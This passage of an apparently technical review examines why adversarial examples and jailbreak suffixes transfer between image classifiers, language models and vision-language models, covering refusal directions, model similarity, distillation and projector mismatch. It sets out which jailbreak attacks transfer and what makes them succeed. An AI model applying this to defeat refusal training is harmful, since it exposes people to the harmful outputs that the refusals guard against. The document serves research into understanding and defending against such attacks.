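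Some of this pattern may come from the sampling method. Random noise varies equally along every axis, so its participation ratio is 3,072. If the samples reach 90% probability after a short gradient step, they remain almost the same as their starting noise, and their ratio stays near the maximum. A high ratio therefore partly reflects how close the samples are to the noise. The calculation with random ellipsoids also covers larger distances than an attack does. Increasing the ellipsoid's dimension reduced the squared distance to a random point from about 500 to about 50, which is an l2 distance of about 7. A perturbation of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has an l2 length of at most 1.7.

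Salvatore and colleagues objected that non-robust features do not explain why robust networks have lower-dimensional manifolds overall. But a network that does not use non-robust features has fewer ways to reach high confidence in a class, so the feature explanation also predicts a smaller set of confidently classified inputs. The correlation between dimension and robustness fits both explanations.

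Their hypothesis explains transfer less well than it explains fragility. Tramèr and colleagues had argued that larger adversarial subspaces are more likely to intersect, and two 3,060-dimensional subspaces of a 3,072-dimensional space must share at least 3,048 dimensions. However, a class region that extends in nearly every direction can still be far away along most of them, which is why random noise is a poor attack. Transfer therefore depends on overlap between the few directions in which each model's boundary is close.

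Evidence from robust networks also appears to contradict this argument. If transfer came from the size of the sets, robust networks should share the fewest adversarial directions, because their sets have fewer dimensions. But in experiments by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, robust ImageNet classifiers had more similar gradient signs than ordinary ones. Small perturbations also transferred better between the robust classifiers, relative to direct attacks, than from an ordinary ResNet-50 to newer ordinary classifiers. Shared features explain this more easily, because adversarial training leaves networks with fewer features on which they can differ.

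## Does geometry explain why jailbreak suffixes transfer between language models?

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that makes one comply anyway, and a jailbreak suffix is a string of text, usually gibberish, that an attacker adds to the end of the request. Some suffixes made on one language model also work on others, much as adversarial examples transfer between image classifiers.

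Other jailbreaks ask the model to play a character who has no rules, or hide the request in a cipher. A finding about role-play may not hold for gibberish suffixes, so it matters which kind of jailbreak each experiment used. "Transfer" can mean that a suffix made for one request also works on other requests to the same model, as a universal perturbation fools one network on most photographs. It can also mean that the suffix works on a different model, which is the sense used for image classifiers.

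### Text has no small steps

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of activations for every token, and the activations at the last token determine what the model writes next.

An attacker can change a pixel by 1/255, but swapping one token for another replaces its whole embedding, and the new embedding may be far from the old one. The loss gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the embedding. The first-order approximation is therefore much less reliable for text than for images, and the smoothness bounds in the theorems would have to cover very long steps.

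A suffix also has no equivalent of the l2 or l-infinity budget that keeps a perturbed image looking the same to a person. Anyone can see a suffix, and the attacker only has to leave the request itself intact. The number of added tokens is a kind of limit, but it doesn't measure how far the model's internal state moves, because one token can change that state more than ten others.

Gradient alignment is the hardest part of the geometric explanation to apply to language models. Two image classifiers receive the same pixels, so the same coordinate in their gradients refers to the same pixel, and the cosine between the gradients is meaningful. A language model's gradients exist only with respect to its own token embeddings, which have 2,048 numbers per token in Llama 3.2 1B and 8,192 in Llama 3 70B. The cosine between vectors of different lengths is undefined. Even if the lengths match, the fifth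 number in one model's embedding has no particular relation to the fifth in another's.

Two language models can take the same text as input, so a researcher could measure how much each string in a fixed list changes each model's tendency to comply, then correlate the two sets of measurements. This would be the closest equivalent of gradient alignment, with whole strings in place of tiny input perturbations.

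### How often do suffixes transfer?

Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that automatically generated suffixes worked on several open and proprietary models. Within months, *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) offered a geometric explanation. It found that in GPT-2 such strings lay closest to the harmful text they had been optimised to produce, and to unseen text with a similar meaning. It proposed that the model responds to the gibberish as though it were a meaningful harmful passage. If different models place similar meanings near each other, the same string might have this effect on all of them, but the paper left transfer as an open problem.

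Later tests found much less transfer than the first reports had suggested. Meade, Patel and Reddy, in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), tested 13 open models and found strong evidence against universal transfer. Arditi and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), generated 100 suffixes, each for a different harmful request, and one stood out for working on a wide range of requests to Qwen 1.8B Chat. They wanted to analyse more suffixes and models, but suffixes that worked across requests and models were hard to find.

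Suffixes can also transfer better in one direction than the other. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, compared Llama 3.2 1B with Qwen 2.5 3B. Suffixes made on Qwen hardly ever worked on Llama, the harder of the two to jailbreak, while suffixes made on Llama worked on Qwen more often.

In the image account, a step that fools the source model also fools any target whose decision boundary is nearer, which may explain this asymmetry. Likewise, a suffix that overcomes strong refusal training may have more than enough effect on a model with weak training. This explanation does not require gradients or shared coordinates, but it covers only how strong a suffix has to be, not why it affects both models in the same way.

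### Movement away from refusal

Ball and colleagues looked for that effect in the models' activations, using the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had described. This direction is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones, taken at the last token and at one chosen layer. Adding it to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse fewer harmful ones.

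Ball and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 13B, all small by current standards. For each of 100 harmful requests, they generated 100 suffixes on each model. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. Another language model judged whether each response was a successful jailbreak and agreed with human judges 98.65% of the time.

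Let v be the refusal direction, a the activations for a request alone, and a′ the activations for the same request with a suffix. Ball and colleagues measured three things:

- the request's refusal score, a · v;
- the push, a · v − a′ · v, which is how far the suffix lowers that score;
- the sideways shift, which is the length of the part of a′ − a perpendicular to v.

In the simplest picture, the model refuses whenever the score is above some threshold. If a request has a score of 10 and the threshold is 4, a suffix succeeds if its push is greater than 6, and the sideways shift makes no difference. This is the kind of linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues considered, applied to activations instead of pixels. The score minus the threshold corresponds to the distance to the decision boundary, and the push to movement towards it.

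Ball and colleagues then estimated how the three quantities together relate to success. Each coefficient in the table is the change in the log-odds of success when one quantity rises by one standard deviation and the others stay at their averages. A coefficient of 3.05 means the odds are multiplied by about 21. The last column is the share of the variation that the three quantities and their interactions account for.

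| Suffixes made on | Tested on | Refusal score | Push | Sideways shift | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Qwen 2.5 | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 | 69% |
| Vicuna | Vicuna | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 | 50% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 | −0.18 (not significant) | 1.06 | 0.53 | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 | Qwen 2.5 | −1.26 | 1.34 | 0.53 | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.2 | not significant | not significant | not significant | 4% |

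A larger push was associated with more success in every row that had enough successes to analyse. Ball and colleagues found that the refusal score by itself had a significant effect only in Vicuna. Once they accounted for the push, a higher score was associated with fewer successes in three of the four models. The threshold picture predicts this, because a request that starts with a higher score needs a larger push. The sideways shift by itself was associated with more success in all four models. Once they accounted for the push, the shift's effect changed sign in two models and was smaller than the push's effect in all four. Movement along one direction therefore accounts for much of the difference between successful and failed suffixes, at least in three of the models.

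The meaning of the requests mattered much less. Ball and colleagues found that a suffix was more likely to work on a request similar in meaning to the one it was made for, but similarity accounted for at most 4.8% of the variation, even when they measured it with the model's own activations.

Only the last two rows of the table concern transfer between models, and each is based on 9,900 combinations. In the Llama-to-Qwen row, increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplies the odds by about 3.8. Ball and colleagues measured the push on the target model with the suffix already in place, so it describes how a successful suffix works. Neither a defender nor an attacker can use it to predict which suffixes will transfer to a model they have not yet tested.

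The regressions also do not explain the main puzzle, which is why the same string of gibberish would lower the refusal score in two models and so transfer between them. Each model has a refusal direction because its developers trained it to refuse, but the two directions belong to separate spaces with unrelated coordinates. We therefore cannot check whether they are parallel, as we can with the gradients of two image classifiers.

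Ball and colleagues ran two interventions to test whether these relationships are causal, although only within single models. First, they reworded requests and checked whether versions with lower refusal scores were easier to jailbreak. The correlation had the expected sign but was weak, at −0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2, which is 0.6% and 3% of the variance. Second, they generated new suffixes for Llama 3.2 with a preference for a larger push. The success rate across 40,000 combinations rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, but fell below 1.4% at the two strongest. A preference for a larger sideways shift raised successes from 29 to 53 in 2,000. The true gains may be smaller, because they chose the best setting on the same data they used to measure the gain, and a single potent suffix can produce many successes.

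### Do similar models share jailbreaks?

Another way to compare two models is to check whether they organise text similarly, whatever coordinates they use. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) makes this comparison for 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. It uses a fixed benchmark that applies 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests. Only two of the strategies add a suffix, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of jailbreak.

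To measure similarity, they gave each model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the activations at the last token, four fifths of the way through the layers. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the nearest activations. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbour pairs found in both, divided by the number found in at least one. Rotating or rescaling a model's activations doesn't change its lists of neighbours, so the measure works for models with different coordinates and numbers of dimensions.

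A similarity of 0.28 means that two models agree on about 44 of each prompt's 100 neighbours. Unrelated lists of neighbours would share about one, a similarity of 0.005. Angell and colleagues rarely saw a value above 0.5, or about 67 shared neighbours.

They then sampled ten responses from each model to each of the 10,329 jailbreak prompts, and a judge scored every response from 0 to 1 for how much it helped with the harmful request. A prompt's strength on the source model was its average score. A prompt succeeded on the target model if its best score there was at least 0.5. For each pair of models, they measured how well strength on the source predicted success on the target using the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

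Some dissimilar pairs of models had a high AUROC, but no highly similar pair had a low one, so similarity looks sufficient but not necessary for a shared ranking of jailbreaks. The relationship was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and Angell and colleagues took this as a sign that it strengthens with scale. However, only six of their models are that large, and three of those are 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Both measures are symmetric, so six models give only 15 distinct pairs, and the full set of 20 gives 190, not the 380 that Angell and colleagues counted.

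The AUROC also differs from a transfer rate. If a target complied with only ten of the 10,329 prompts, and these were the ten strongest on the source, the AUROC would be 1 even though most prompts that work on the source would fail on the target. A high value means that two models are weak to the same prompts in roughly the same order. This is close to the string comparison that could replace gradient alignment, but the strings are mostly human-readable templates that nobody crafted on the source model.

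In the image account, the equivalent of a jailbreak's strength on the source model is how far an adversarial example goes past the source's decision boundary. A prompt that gets a harmful answer in all ten samples is probably further past the point of compliance than one that succeeds once, so it can still work despite larger differences between the models. Shared training might instead explain the similarity result, because models from one developer may have both similar activations and similar refusal training, which would give them the same weak points. Angell and colleagues measured similarity only on harmless prompts to keep refusal out of the measurement, but similarity and transfer could still have a common cause.

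In the revised version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026), prompts that ask the model to take on a persona transferred far more often than prompts written in a cipher. The paper's explanation is that models represent natural language in similar ways, whereas ciphers exploit quirks of individual models. Differences in ability could also explain some of the gap, because a model that cannot decode a cipher cannot answer the hidden request helpfully. Cipher prompts would therefore fail on many weaker models even if those models had no better defences.

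Suffixes don't fit neatly into this comparison because they are neither natural language nor a cipher that the model has to decode. Whether evidence about other jailbreaks applies to them depends on whether all jailbreaks work the same way internally. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) suggested in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* that different types of jailbreak may share a mechanism. However, other researchers trained classifiers to predict jailbreak success from activations, using 10,800 attempts of 35 kinds, and found that a classifier trained on one family of attacks did not work well on others.

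### Making two models more alike

Angell and colleagues also tried to raise similarity directly. In each of three pairs of models from different families, they fine-tuned a student model to imitate a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. To preserve the student's refusal training, the only harmful requests in the training data were paired with refusals that the student itself had written, 5,120 in all.

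Similarity rose early in training and then levelled off. With Gemma 2 27B as the teacher and Qwen 2.5 14B as the student, it rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours to 59. It rose by 0.10 to 0.12 for the other two pairs. Distillation between models of the same family hardly changed their similarity.

The benchmark prompts that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher, at every strength threshold that Angell and colleagues tried. The teacher never changed, so the gain came entirely from a change in which prompts counted as strong on the student. Perhaps the student had acquired the teacher's weaknesses. Alternatively, the added refusals may simply have made the student harder to jailbreak, so that only generally potent prompts, which would work better on any target, still counted as strong. Testing the same prompts on an unrelated third model would help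 to separate the two explanations. The growth in transfer also did not closely follow the growth in similarity. Angell and colleagues attributed this to having measured similarity at only one layer.

They ran a separate test with suffixes, which is more relevant to the question. For each pair, they made suffixes on the student before and after distillation and tried both sets on the teacher. Suffixes from the distilled student worked better at every threshold. Here the student's gradients shaped the attack, so the result resembles Ma and colleagues' experiment with image classifiers, in which matching another network's predictions made a network a better source of adversarial examples. The suffix test is small, with three pairs, one kind of attack and one training run per pair, but it is the best evidence that greater similarity between language models leads to more suffix transfer.

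The distillation result also favours a version of the shared-features explanation. The teacher's answers to harmless instructions contained no examples of harmful compliance, yet training the student to imitate them made its weaknesses in refusal more like the teacher's. Presumably the two models came to process ordinary text more similarly, and the suffixes exploited some of that processing. None of these studies identified the features involved or ran a text version of Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with perturbed and relabelled images.

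### Attacks on inputs and attacks on internal states

Gupta and colleagues (2025), in work they later revised as *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, distinguished two ways in which models can be similar. Two models may organise information in the same way but use unrelated coordinates, or they may also use the same coordinates. Gupta and colleagues argued that attacks on the input can transfer in either case, while attacks on a model's internal state transfer only if the coordinates match.

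A pair of linear models makes the argument concrete. Model A turns an input x into an internal state h = Mx, where M is a matrix, and outputs w · h. Model B rotates everything inside by a matrix Q, so that its internal state is QMx and its output weights are Qw. Rotation preserves dot products, so

Qw · QMx = w · Mx,

and the two models give the same output for every input. A change r to the input therefore changes both outputs by the same amount, w · Mr. An attack on the input transfers perfectly.

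Now suppose the attacker adds a vector δ of length ε directly to model A's internal state. The best choice is δ = εw/‖w‖, which raises the output by ε‖w‖. Adding the same numbers to model B's internal state raises its output by

δ · Qw = ε‖w‖ cos(w, Qw).

If Q is a random rotation in n dimensions, this cosine is typically about 1/√n in size. With 4,096 dimensions, the attack is about 1/64 as effective on B as on A, and half the time it pushes the wrong way. The attack fails on B because the two models use different coordinates, even though they behave identically. An attacker who knew Q could recover the full effect by adding Qδ instead.

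Gupta and colleagues studied four settings, starting with the linear models in their proof. In the second, they attacked the internal states of ImageNet classifiers. These attacks were as successful against the source model as pixel attacks, but they failed to transfer. In the third, they inserted freely chosen vectors among a language model's embeddings, which requires access to the model's internals. Some of these attacks jailbroke the source model, but they failed on independently developed models. Success on the source model varied a great deal with the random start. The fourth setting was vision-language models, which answer questions about images.

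To test the other half of the claim, they built language models that do share coordinates. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets for up to 800 steps and saved the weights along the way, which gave 13 closely related models. The activations of any two of these had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models. Attacks on the inserted vectors transferred consistently among the 13, often with the same success rate as on the source model.

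The gap in the cosines is large, but 800 steps of fine-tuning leave a model nearly unchanged. Attacking one of these models with a vector made on another is almost the same as attacking the original, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of shared coordinates from the effect of the models being similar in every other way. It does show that the explanation for image models applies, with little change, to closely related language models. Their embeddings form a common space, so one can compare their gradients with a cosine, as one does for pixels.

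Gupta and colleagues also compared the overall structure of two sets of activations using a similarity score called CKA, which, like Angell and colleagues' measure, ignores rotations. Scores for independent models ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99. Some independent models therefore organise text in nearly the same way even though their activations point in unrelated directions. A suffix enters as text, so it can affect two models similarly even when the cosine between their activations is near zero. In the last section's toy networks with superposed features, rotating all the internal directions together likewise left the best input attack unchanged.

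### Why image jailbreaks rarely transfer

A vision-language model joins an image encoder to a language model through a projector, a small network that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can process alongside its token embeddings. An attacker can perturb an image so that the model complies with harmful requests. In a test of more than 40 such models, however, image jailbreaks that worked on the model they were made against had little or no effect on others. Making one image jailbreak against several models at once did not improve transfer.

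The failure of image jailbreaks to transfer between vision-language models was surprising, because adversarial images transfer between classifiers and text jailbreaks sometimes transfer between language models. Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts on the language model like an attack on its internal state. Text reaches every model as discrete tokens, but each vision-language model has its own projector, and different projectors turn the same image perturbation into nearly perpendicular vectors.

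Three results support this. Text jailbreaks did transfer between vision-language models, at rates that depended on the target. Gupta and colleagues passed 100 CIFAR-10 images through pairs of models. No pair had similar activations just after the projector, but pairs with the same language model had similar activations again at the final layer. Finally, when they skipped the projector and attacked the vectors the language model receives, the attacks transferred.

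The explanation has a gap, though, because the attacker changes pixels, and all the models receive the same pixels. In the rotation example, a change to the input transfers perfectly no matter how differently the two models represent it. Ordinary adversarial examples also transfer between ImageNet classifiers, even though their internal representations have unrelated coordinates. Perpendicular vectors after the projector are therefore not enough to block transfer unless the language models behind the projectors use the same coordinates for their input vectors. If they don't, the explanation also requires that the systems compute different things from a perturbed image, which the argument about coordinates does not establish.

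Image jailbreaks may transfer poorly partly because of the attacker's goal. An image jailbreak has to produce one particular kind of behaviour, so it resembles a targeted attack, and targeted examples rarely transferred between the ImageNet networks that Liu and colleagues tested. But text jailbreaks with the same goal transfer better, so the way the image enters the system probably matters too.

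Earlier results on image encoders fit the idea that alignment matters. Wang, Zheng and colleagues' attacks transferred well between robust encoders that were all fine-tuned from CLIP. These encoders therefore probably represented images in nearly the same coordinates, like the 13 versions of Llama. However, attacks made on CLIP itself almost never worked on them, so common ancestry alone does not guarantee transfer.

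If mismatched projectors do protect vision-language models, developers could unintentionally remove that protection by reusing one encoder and projector across several products, which would align the models' coordinates. Some researchers also argue that the representations of different models converge as the models grow. Gupta and colleagues point out that, if so, attacks on internal states might begin to transfer between models that different developers trained separately.
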